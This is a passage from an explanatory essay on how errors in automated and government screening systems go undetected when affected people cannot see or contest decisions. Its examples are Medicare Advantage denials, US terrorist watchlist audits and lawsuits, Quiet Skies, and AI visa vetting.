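# Detecting AI failures when the people affected cannot see or contest the outcome

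## Why error correction depends on complaints

Governments and companies use automated systems to choose whom to investigate, whom to search and whose claim to refuse. Some are machine-learning models, which learn from past cases and give each person or claim a risk score that ranks it for investigation. Others are simpler, such as a watchlist that officials keep or a fixed rule that compares two databases. All of them make mistakes, and an organisation usually learns of a mistake when the affected person notices and complains. "Affected person" here means anyone about whom the system produces a score, match or decision, whether or not they know it.

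Relying on complaints to correct errors works fairly well for a wrong electricity bill. The customer has notice, a message stating the decision and ideally the reason for it, and redress, a procedure in which someone reviews the decision and can correct it. If either is missing, errors can continue for years without anyone in charge hearing of them. Watchlists and fixed rules are good evidence about this problem because secrecy prevents complaints however the decision was made, though they are poor evidence about the accuracy of machine learning.

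### From injury to complaint

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, split the process by which an injury becomes a legal dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising an experience as an injury. Their example is shipyard workers who installed insulation. These workers had long taken it for granted that their breathing would suffer, and asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they stopped doing so. Blaming is holding someone responsible, such as the employer or the manufacturer, and claiming is asking them for a remedy. Only a small fraction of injuries lead to a claim. Most of the rest drop out before any institution hears of them, and Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming might be the critical step. They also conceded that naming is hard to study, because asking workers about symptoms changes what they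 notice.

For automated decisions it helps to split claiming in two, since a person who is ready to complain may have nowhere to send the complaint. The affected person must feel some effect, trace it to the decision, have a way to contest it, and use that way. So:

complaints seen = errors × P(feels an effect) × P(traces it to the decision) × P(has a way to contest it) × P(uses it)

Each probability applies only to the people who got through the previous step. The formula gives an expected number, and it leaves out complaints from people the system judged correctly.

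The probabilities of the four steps multiply, so if half the people drop out at each step, only about 6% of errors produce a complaint. If any one probability is zero, there will be no complaints however many errors occur, so the absence of complaints is no evidence about the error rate. If all four are above zero, complaints provide some evidence, but organisations rarely know what share of errors lead to one. Ten complaints point to 1,000 errors if that share is 1%, and to 10,000 if it is 0.1%.

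New York City received two complaints in two years under Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools and to tell candidates about the tools in advance. This low count was little evidence of compliance, because an applicant whose employer never disclosed a tool would not have known to complain about it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary of the audit, reports that city staff checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.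 These are compliance problems and do not measure how many applicants the tools wrongly rejected.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency screens a million people, 100 of whom are true targets. (These numbers are invented.) The base rate, meaning the share of true targets among everyone screened, is 1 in 10,000. The system flags 80 of the 100 targets and 1 in every 1,000 non-targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
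|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 80 | 20 (missed cases) | 100 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 (false flags) | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

A false flag is a person the system wrongly picks out, and a missed case is a person it should have picked out but did not. A vendor could truthfully say that this system is right 99.9% of the time. Yet 1,000 of its 1,080 flags, about 93%, fall on the wrong people, because true targets are so rare. If the million people included 10,000 true targets, the same system would produce 8,000 correct flags and 990 false ones.

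Suppose half of the 1,000 people wrongly flagged feel an effect, such as a delayed payment (500). If one in five of those traces it to the screening (100), half of those find a way to contest it (50), and one in five of those files a complaint, there will be ten complaints. A manager who compares ten complaints with a million people screened will probably think the system is working well.

If the agency keeps the screening secret, nobody can trace anything to it, so complaints fall from ten to zero while false flags stay at 1,000. If a faulty update then raised false flags to 10,000, there would still be no complaints.

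The 20 missed cases would rarely lead to complaints. Someone whom a fraud model overlooks has no reason to complain, and the people who pay for the fraud can rarely trace it to a score that was too low. Complaints therefore reveal, at best, one of the two kinds of error. An agency that judged itself by complaints alone could improve its record by flagging fewer people, even if it missed more fraud as a result.

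### Four kinds of invisibility

Where people drop out of the chain depends on what they cannot see.

- The system is secret: a tax office keeps a list of suspected cheats and has never disclosed that the list exists.
- The decision is secret: everyone knows that websites target their job adverts, but nobody gets word of an advert that a website did not show them.
- The person knows the decision but not the reason: airport staff search the same traveller on every trip and do not explain why.
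- Each person knows their own decision, but nobody sees the pattern across people: a bank refuses a customer a loan, and the customer cannot tell whether it refuses people of the same ethnicity more often than others.

The advert example comes from *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), which also makes the broader point that people judge whether others treat them fairly partly by comparison, such as by seeing which colleagues get promoted or what the next supermarket charges. Automated systems that treat each person separately remove much of what people could compare. On the bank example, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that customers would struggle to discover discrimination even if they knew an algorithm had made the decision, and that the experts who built the system may not know how it will behave in use.

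A hidden pattern is the hardest of these problems to fix. Telling people about a decision and giving the reasons for it would solve the other two, but neither step reveals a pattern across decisions. A bank could send every refused customer a prompt and truthful letter, and none of them could tell from it that the bank refuses one group more than another. Someone has to compare the decisions, which occasionally happens by luck. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case, in which the technology entrepreneur Hansson could compare his Apple Card with his wife's because they shared a household. He noticed that his credit limit was 20 times hers, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns.

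Shen and colleagues collected a number of cases in which developers missed a fault that came to light only once people were using the system. Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before using it, but users posted pictures, compared the results and found that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Another product team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. In both cases users could see the faulty output on their own screens. An organisation loses this check when outsiders cannot see its system's output, as when a risk score stays in a benefits office's files.

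### Selective labels

An organisation that cannot rely on complaints may turn to its own records, but these show the true answer only for the cases that the system, or the people using it, selected to test. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them.

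*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a problem D'Amour met as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would decide better than its loan officers. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check who was right from the repayment record. When the system would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made. Loans that go bad show up in the lender's accounts, but refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant, and the lender never sees the error.

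Which errors go unrecorded depends on what happens after a flag. In lending, a flagged application is rejected without further review, so false flags go unrecorded. In fraud control, a flag starts an investigation, and a competent and fair investigator will clear the innocent. The fraud that the system missed goes unrecorded instead, because nobody opens the files of people with low scores.

Investigating only the cases a model flags can also prevent the model from being corrected. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines insurers who always investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. If the model wrongly rates one type of claim as harmless, the insurer never investigates claims of that type and so never collects the evidence that would correct the model. In the paper's simulations, this strategy could fail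 to find the true pattern of fraud however many claims the insurer checked. Choosing claims at random, with higher odds for the more suspicious ones, did find it. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from simulated claims, and the general conditions for success remain a conjecture.

A random sample avoids the problem of selective labels because cases are drawn by chance and checked in full, regardless of what the system concluded about them. Apart from luck, the sampled cases resemble the rest, so their error rate is a fair estimate of the overall error rate, with a margin that narrows as the sample grows. Statistical corrections without such a sample solve only part of the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees things that never enter the data. Its method then gives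 only a range for the true value, and narrowing that range to a single answer requires extra assumptions about how the decision-maker selected the cases.

Sampling works only if someone can establish the right answer afterwards. A doctor can reread a medical file, but a bank can learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid only by lending the money.

### How few people contest a denial they can see

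Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorization for many costlier services, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. A denial is about as visible as a decision can be, because it concerns a specific service that a doctor requested, such as a scan or hospital stay, and there is an appeals procedure. Staff, in-house clinical criteria and software all contribute to these denials, so figures on appeals are evidence of who contests a decision but only weak evidence of how accurate the AI is.

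Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%) of the 52.8 million prior authorization requests they ruled on in 2024, according to an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the 2024 appeals succeeded at least in part.

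Newer figures leave out the share of denials that people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, for 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers said they overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests. This measure differs from the 2024 one, and the rules behind it do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

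About 3.6 million denials in 2024 thus went unchallenged. Applying the 80.7% to them and concluding that nearly three million were wrong would repeat the selective-labels mistake, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that some appeals may succeed because the doctor supplies paperwork that was missing the first time.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had used the better method a few years earlier. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), inspectors drew a random sample from all the denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts, and physicians when the case depended on medical need, reviewed 247 prior-authorization files. A panel of three physicians had to agree before a service counted as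 medically necessary. The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.9% to 19.3%, because the sample was small.

So the error rate among all denials was far below what the success of appeals would suggest. But roughly four in five of the denials that broke the coverage rules still stood after three months. Those that insurers had reversed by then made up 2.8% of all denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that anyone appealed, but most patients and doctors had not appealed.

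The insurers' trade group, AHIP, called the picture misleading. It replied that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the reviewers objected to only 33 of 247 denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). This is a fair point, and it puts wrong denials at well under 1% of all requests, but that would still mean about 85,000 a year at these 15 insurers if the sampled week was typical. AHIP could also have pointed out that in many of these cases the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before any MRI scan, and that official guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to say whether Medicare's administrators would have forbidden this. Neither argument explains why so many of the wrong denials were not overturned.

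The same pattern appears where more is at stake. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, often right after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The appeals don't show how many of the 82% that were not appealed were also wrong.

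The 2019 sample also included refusals to pay for care already provided. In one case, an insurer refused a $108 physical therapy claim because of a programming error. Its software should have sent certain bills to a human reviewer, but it did not, and it chose the wrong taxpayer number for the provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the error after HHS OIG asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

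## The US terrorist watchlist and No Fly List

A traveller whom airport staff search on every trip may be on the US terrorist watchlist, share a name with someone who is, or have been unlucky with random checks. The government will usually not say which, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses a scan at least knows about the refusal. Officials, rather than a machine-learning model, decide who goes on the watchlist. Inspectors, judges, an oversight board and a complaints office have all looked for errors in it, and each found a different kind.

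### How a name gets on the list

Before 2004, US agencies kept at least a dozen separate watchlists. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, now keeps a single merged list. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies nominate people for the list. Nominations linked to international terrorism pass through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of suspects. Only the FBI nominates people linked only to domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center then accepts or rejects each nomination without a judge's involvement.

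In most cases, a person can be listed on reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism or helping it, have done so, or intend to. This is a lower standard than police need for an arrest. The record must also contain enough identifying detail for a screener to recognise the person. What happens next depends on which subset of the list the name goes into. The effects below are GAO's examples for US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

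| Subset | Test for inclusion | Examples of effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government site abroad, or of violent terrorism the person is capable of | Cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra screening at airports, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
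| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Same as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists (the default) | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | Below reasonable suspicion, but connected to a suspect | Citizens may lose faster airport screening; permanent residents may face extra immigration checks |

The centre exports these subsets to screening agencies, which consult them when someone crosses a border, buys an airline ticket, or applies for a visa, a passport, a security clearance or a gun. Police officers can see a match at a traffic stop, along with an instruction to approach the person cautiously and call the centre.

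An innocent traveller can be searched because they are confused with someone on the list, or because an agency listed them without enough evidence or forgot to remove them. It can also happen when everyone has followed the rules, since a reasonable suspicion may be wrong. To the traveller, all of these are errors, but an auditor who checks only whether officials followed the rules will miss the last kind.

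The watchlist held about 1.1 million people in August 2024, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. These figures come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes whose members can read classified files. Other published totals are higher. CBS News reported about 1.8 million names in November 2022, citing Senate investigators, and about 2 million a year later. The totals may differ partly because some count names or records instead of people, and someone with several aliases has several records. At the end of 2008, for example, the list held more than 1.1 million identities but only about 400,000 individuals.

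### Why officials neither confirm nor deny a listing

The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the list. According to GAO's summary, the government reasons that confirmation could expose sources and methods, and that suspects who learned their status could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. The FBI therefore instructs police officers not to tell drivers about a match. Agencies typically respond to freedom-of-information requests by neither confirming nor denying that any records exist. A transport worker who loses a security credential may receive a summary of the evidence, but not confirmation of a listing. The main exception is for US persons denied boarding because of the No Fly List, who can learn their status through a process that a court required the government to provide.

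The policy works only if officials rarely tell people that they are not on the list. If officials gave that answer to everyone it applied to, silence would confirm that a person was on the list.

This secrecy makes it hard for people to complain about errors. Some screening has no visible effect, as when an official checks a visa application against the list. Travellers who notice extra searches cannot tell whether the list is the reason, because random selection, a criminal record or a past immigration violation can have the same result. People can file a complaint, but they have to do so without knowing what they are complaining about.

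### What inspectors found in the records

Inspectors can examine watchlist records without waiting for a complaint. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published a follow-up audit of the list in 2007, two years after its first. The screening centre was then running two linked versions of its database that should have been identical, but on 16 March 2007 one held 689,631 records and the other 689,613. The discrepancy surprised the centre's chief information officer, who then learned that the technical staff already knew the counts sometimes differed, though nobody appeared to have investigated why.

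Ten days later the gap was 38 records. Five were missing from the version that fed most screening agencies, and another 33 should not have been in either version. One of the missing suspects had been off the exported list for more than three months. In another case, the software delayed a deletion request for two months and carried it out only after the counterterrorism centre had nominated the same person again. That person was then off the list for about a month, until the inspectors asked about it. No suspect would have reported these missed cases, which were found by counting the records in two databases.

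In September 2006 the centre's own staff noticed 2,682 records that were not going to any screening agency, which later became the best-known finding of the audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The audit reported that 2,118 of these records, or 79%, did not belong in the database. A manual review of the remaining 564 found eight that the centre had failed to list properly and that needed a new nomination. The 79% rate cannot be generalised to the other 99% or so of the database, because staff examined these records only after noticing something odd about them. The records also could not get anyone stopped while no agency was receiving them. It is more worrying that the centre had no regular process for finding such records.

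Inspectors also examined 50 FBI additions and changes to the list. In 16 of them (32%), they found a total of 28 inconsistencies in identifying details between the nomination form and one or more databases. All 16 concerned international terrorism. FBI analysts often added details from case files to one database without passing them on. The inspectors chose the 50 cases by judgement, not at random, so the 32% is not an estimate for the whole list. An inconsistent passport number makes screeners more likely to stop the wrong traveller or miss the person who is listed, but it does not mean that the listed person is innocent.

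In a test of 105 records that had gone through the centre's routine quality review, 38% contained errors or inconsistencies that the review had missed. Records that staff had checked in targeted special projects were generally sound. The centre could evidently find errors when it checked carefully, but it had no complete written procedure for routine reviews and no regular way of checking its reviewers' work.

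### The check that already worked

The screening centre routinely corrected one type of error, mistaken identity. When a name seems to match, the officer on the spot calls the centre, which compares the person with the record. The centre logged more than 99,000 such encounters between December 2003 and May 2007, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. In 43.4% of them, the person was not the one on the list, and the centre told the officer so. It therefore caught roughly 43,000 mix-ups without a complaint, though some travellers may have missed their flights first.

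The call establishes only whether the traveller is the person on the list, not whether that person should be on it, so a wrongly listed traveller will produce a confirmed match every time. A manager could count the 53.4% of calls that ended in a match as successes, though some will have involved people who were wrongly listed.

The inspectors recommended that the centre review the records of the people who came up most often in encounters, since it knew which identities these were, without waiting for complaints. Those with most to gain from a correction would then get one without knowing that they were on the list. The centre could do this without notifying anyone, so the review would also avoid the government's main argument for secrecy.

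### What the 35 percent measures

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) compared a sample of terrorism case files from FBI field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis with the watchlist. FBI policy required agents to nominate the subject of every international terrorism investigation, including preliminary ones, and of every full domestic one. Agents had failed to do so in 32 of 216 investigations (15%), leaving 35 subjects off the list. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork. Many agents working on domestic cases did not know the rule existed.

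The FBI also mishandled removals. In 85 closed cases, it took 61 subjects off the list late, after 60 days on average, and left seven on it contrary to policy. Officials encountered nine of the people removed late a total of 13 times while they were still listed, and at least six of those encounters delayed the person's travel. The inspectors also confirmed that officials had mistaken at least one other person for one of these former suspects, so a record that should have been removed could cause trouble for people who had never been under investigation.

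The inspectors requested every identity on the list that came from the FBI and received 68,669. About 35% of these, or 24,000, were attached to FBI cases that had no current terrorism designation. Many of the cases had an outdated terrorism classification, and others had a classification unrelated to terrorism. The inspectors examined a sample and found that many of the people had been listed appropriately at first but should have been removed when the case closed. One person stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed.

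The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, announced the audit under the headline *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. Its Washington director said the report strongly suggested that hundreds of thousands of people were being wrongly identified as terrorists. The audit does not support a number that high, because the 35% applies to identities from one agency, which made up about 6% of the 1.1 million on the list, and the list averaged just over two records per person. Even if the 35% applied to the whole list, it would come to about 140,000 people.

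The audit compared records with rules, not with the truth about each person, so its 35% figure also does not measure how many people were innocent. A terrorism suspect's record would count towards the 35% if it was tied to a case with an obsolete code. A harmless person under preliminary investigation would fall in the other 65%, because policy required the FBI to list them. The true share of innocent people among the FBI's entries could therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

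The ACLU's other complaint, that large parts of the list had no formal process for updating or removing records, was better supported. One FBI division had been sending nominations directly to the counterterrorism centre without the required review, often with little or no information about the person's link to terrorism. The division had no active process for removing these records, so they could stay on the list indefinitely.

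Courthouse News reported that when inspectors returned some years later, they found no investigation in which the FBI had failed to nominate the subject, compared with 15% in 2009. "Redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters still caused delays. Repeated inspection seems to have fixed the failure to nominate, which nobody affected would have reported.

### What complaints have found

Anyone who has had trouble at an airport or border can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). If staff find that the trouble is related to the watchlist, the screening centre reviews the record with the agency that made the nomination. The applicant then gets a letter, which may say that the government has made any necessary changes to their records. The letter may also include a redress number to enter when buying tickets, so that the airline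 system stops confusing them with someone else.

People are bad at guessing whether they are on the list. In 2022, 370 people said they believed they were on it, and nine were right, according to the oversight board's report.

GAO examined all of the roughly 20,000 inquiries that US persons submitted between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023, regardless of what the applicants believed. Only 289 (about 1.5%) concerned the watchlist, and 21 of those came from people whom screeners had confused with someone on it. The other 268 applicants were on the list. The government removed 88 of them (33%), moved nine (3%) to a less severe subset and left 171 (64%) where they were.

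These two counts suggest that most applicants who were on the list had not said they suspected it. GAO's count of 268 averages about 146 a year, compared with nine correct guesses in 2022. The comparison is rough because the two bodies may have counted somewhat different groups. But it fits the reasons applicants gave for complaining. They described things that had happened to them, such as extra screening before boarding or being refused Global Entry, the US scheme for faster passage through border control, and could not see the cause.

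The one-in-three removal rate is high, but it cannot be applied to the whole list, just as Medicare's 80.7% appeal success rate cannot be applied to denials that nobody appealed. The 268 people had travelled or applied for something, noticed a problem, found the right office and thought it worth writing to. Someone with a good reason to fear scrutiny might prefer not to. All 268 were also US persons, who make up about half a percent of the list and whose records are reviewed more regularly. The figures provide almost no evidence about the other 99.5%, who are mostly foreigners who have never been in a US airport. The rate of nine in 370 cannot be projected either, because it measures how often worried travellers correctly guess that they are listed, not whether the nine listings were right.

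Removal does not prove that the original listing was wrong. GAO gives several reasons for removing a name. Some involve errors from the start, such as false evidence against the person or an innocent traveller's details ending up in a suspect's record. But a person may also be removed after cutting ties with a suspect, and that listing may have been correct when it was made. GAO did not break the 88 removals down by cause.

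The 171 unchanged listings are just as ambiguous. The agencies that had put these people on the list also reviewed the evidence, which the applicants generally could not see or answer. If an informant's story contained an error, officials who believed the informant would not catch it in a review.

US persons on the No Fly List have two further stages of review. In the second stage, they can ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons for it. Nine people did so in the period GAO studied. One moved to a lower subset, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. In the third stage, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, makes a final decision. One person reached this stage and stayed on the list, but a single case is very little evidence of how fair the stage is.

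Most other ways to complain lead back to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). TSA's ombudsman, for example, would refer a traveller with a watchlist problem there. The department's inspector general can investigate a complaint but cannot grant redress. The UN's sanctions list, by contrast, has an ombudsperson who examines individual listings.

In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations, and the agencies that commented agreed with all of those addressed to them. GAO recommended that the counterterrorism centre review its nominations of US persons every year. The screening centre was already supposed to review all US persons on the list twice a year, and GAO recommended that it start tracking whether it did so on time. By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one of the 24 recommendations.

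### What lawsuits brought to light

In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, arrived at San Francisco airport in a wheelchair, recovering from surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because her name was on the No Fly List. She flew to Malaysia the next day, but the State Department then revoked her student visa. She used the redress process of the time, and about a year later received a letter that did not say whether she had ever been on a list.

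She sued in 2006. The government fought the case for eight years, partly by invoking state secrets, and an appeals court revived it twice. The cause came out only in 2013, when her lawyers deposed the FBI agent who had nominated her almost nine years earlier. He was supposed to tick the lists on which she should *not* appear. He misread the form and ticked the lists he wanted her on, which put her on the No Fly List by mistake. He learned of the error at the deposition.

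In *Ibrahim v. DHS* (2014), Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records. By then the government had conceded that Ibrahim was no threat to national security, and her lawyers had done more than $3.6 million worth of work. The FBI could have found the mistake at almost any time by asking the agent whether her listing was what he intended, but nobody had a reason to ask. An audit of the records might well have missed it, because the form matched the database.

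Her later listings are less clear-cut. A 2019 appeals court opinion on her legal fees disclosed that the government had put her back on the watchlist under an exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. Winning the argument about the form did not establish why officials were interested in her or restore her visa.

In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown ruled for 13 US citizens and permanent residents who had sued after airlines would not let them board. She held that the redress process violated their constitutional right to due process because it gave people who lost the ability to fly no notice of why and no real chance to answer. The government told seven of the 13 that they were no longer on the list or had never been on it. It also changed its rules in 2015, introducing the process under which US persons denied boarding can learn their No Fly status and sometimes the reasons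 for it. An appeals court upheld the new process in 2019. The process does not cover foreigners or people on the Selectee lists.

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said FBI agents told him in Sudan in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off without explaining why he had been on. It then argued that there was nothing left for a court to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had promised not to put him back on the basis of what it currently knew, but that did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things in future. The Court decided only that his case could go on, and did not rule on whether the listing had been justified. (Who may sue in the first place is a separate obstacle.)

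The case matters for detection because the government had been able to end a lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the list before anyone examined the error. Suing also prompts a file review. GAO reports that when someone who has applied for redress goes to court, the screening centre gives the agencies involved ten days to send any new information about that person. The ordinary redress process had no overall deadline. People with a lawyer could therefore get the quickest review, but if they were quietly removed from the list, they and the public might not learn what had gone wrong.

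### The dispute over telling people who are repeatedly searched

Only people on the No Fly List can find out that they are listed. The oversight board split over whether US persons whom officials repeatedly search should also be able to find out that they are on the wider watchlist.

The argument for notifying such people is that they can lose a great deal without ever being refused a flight. They may face hours of questioning each time they return to the country, miss connections, or give up travelling to see relatives. They cannot rebut evidence that they do not know exists. Many will already suspect that they are listed, so confirming it reveals less than it would to someone who has noticed nothing. Fewer than 6,000 US persons are on the list, so the government could feasibly review their requests individually.

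Being searched, however, reveals less about whether someone is listed than being refused a flight does. Most people who suspect they are listed are wrong, as the nine in 370 figure shows, and a real suspect benefits from knowing whether they are listed. A terrorist group could send several members through airports, have them apply, and use whoever was told they were not listed. The government could refuse to answer in dangerous cases, but applicants would soon learn that a refusal meant they were listed.

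Both arguments seem strong to an outsider, and public evidence is not enough to determine how much confirming a person's status would harm an investigation. Notice would help most with mistakes that only the affected person can correct, such as a false account of where they were. Other mistakes can be corrected without it, which narrows the dispute. A second official could catch a slip like the one on Ibrahim's form just by checking the nomination with the agent who made it, and the inspector general's idea of reviewing the people stopped most often would have covered many such cases without any disclosure.

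### Quiet Skies

TSA also ran a programme called Quiet Skies for people who were not on the watchlist. It used fixed rules based on travel patterns and intelligence to select passengers for extra screening for a period. From 2018, teams of undercover air marshals also sat on some of these passengers' flights and took notes. *The Boston Globe* disclosed the surveillance in July 2018, reporting that marshals recorded whether passengers slept, fidgeted or went to the toilet, and that some marshals thought the work was a waste of time. The newspaper later reported that officials had told congressional staff that marshals had watched about 5,000 US citizens over a few months and that none had merited further scrutiny.

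A passenger watched by an undercover marshal does not notice and so has no reason to complain. That part of the programme became public only because marshals talked to a newspaper.

In November 2020, an audit by the homeland security department's inspector general followed. *TSA Needs to Improve Management of the Quiet Skies Program* found that TSA had not set goals and measures that could show whether the programme worked, and had not always followed its own guidance. The auditors blamed a lack of central oversight. Without a measure of results, TSA could not say how many of its flags were false or whether the rules found dangerous passengers any better than chance would. The 5,000 fruitless observations do not answer this either, because people who plan to attack aircraft are so rare that even a good set of rules might find none in a sample of that size.

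Quiet Skies ended in June 2025. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack, and she accused the previous administration of using it politically. The department said TSA would keep its other vetting of passengers. A year earlier, air marshals had disclosed that Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence, was under observation. The program ended about four and a half years after the audit, and this seems to have happened more because a well-connected person learned she was being watched than because of what the inspectors found.

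### Cuts to the oversight bodies

The oversight board published its watchlist report on 23 January 2025. The day before, President Trump had threatened to dismiss its Democratic members unless they resigned by the 23rd, according to the *January U.S. Newsletter* of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Trump removed all three within days. Two of them sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold and they did not return. In *Surveillance Without Scrutiny*, Nojeim (2025) saw the dismissals as part of a wider effort to shield the government from scrutiny.

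That left one member, Beth Williams. CDT had warned that the dismissals would leave the board without the quorum it needs to begin investigations and issue reports. Williams has kept the board active in some form. In April 2026 it released a report that supported the government's powers under Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The board's *Events and Press* page also lists a speech by Williams that month and work on transatlantic data transfers.

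Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who said that the board was supposed to be independent and have several members, and that it was now neither. The article also notes that the board had played a major role in exposing violations under Section 702 because its members could read classified material. The one remaining member can still read that material, but a single-member board cannot show the public a disagreement like the one in the 2025 report, where people who had all seen the secret evidence disagreed about notice.

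The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints about the department and advised on its programmes, including the passenger-screening rules behind Quiet Skies. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss almost all of the office's roughly 150 staff, along with the staff of two immigration ombudsman offices. A spokesperson said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After civil rights groups sued, the department told the court that it would keep the offices and carry out their legally required duties, which it did with far fewer staff.

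Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* had argued that the watchlist needed more far-reaching changes than the board proposed. Instead, the agencies were left to make the changes themselves, and fewer outsiders could check whether they had, though GAO and the inspectors general still had the power to do so.

### Artificial intelligence in visa vetting

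In GAO's 2025 account of the watchlist, officials nominate people and decide whether to add them, and no machine-learning model is involved. The clearest reports of AI use concern visas. *Axios* reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would cancel visas as a result. The report gave no error rate and did not describe any check on posts the software did not flag.

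It is hard to say how much the software contributed. University professors sued over the arrests and visa cancellations of pro-Palestinian students, and at the trial in July 2025 a senior immigration official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. Other people had compiled the list, and human analysts wrote the reports on it.

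In December 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence and citizenship, announced a new vetting centre in Atlanta that would use AI among other tools to screen applicants. The announcement also gave no accuracy figures. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring and a way for affected people to appeal. It exempts national security systems. Agencies test the systems they run and can waive the safeguards for a particular use.

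Errors can surface quickly when outsiders see a system's output, as happened with a simpler system in spring 2025. Immigration officials used ordinary database matching to check the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against an FBI database of criminal records. They got about 6,400 matches and ended the records of thousands of students in the system that tracks student visas, which put the students' right to stay in doubt. Many of the matches were for dismissed charges or minor offences such as speeding.

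The government did not tell most of these students, but their universities could see the same database and noticed the changes. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in dozens of them ordered the government to restore records. On 25 April, a few weeks after the terminations began, the government said it would reinstate all the records while it wrote a new policy, whereas Ibrahim had waited almost nine years just to learn about the form.

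## Ombudsmen compared: the UN sanctions list and Australia's Robodebt

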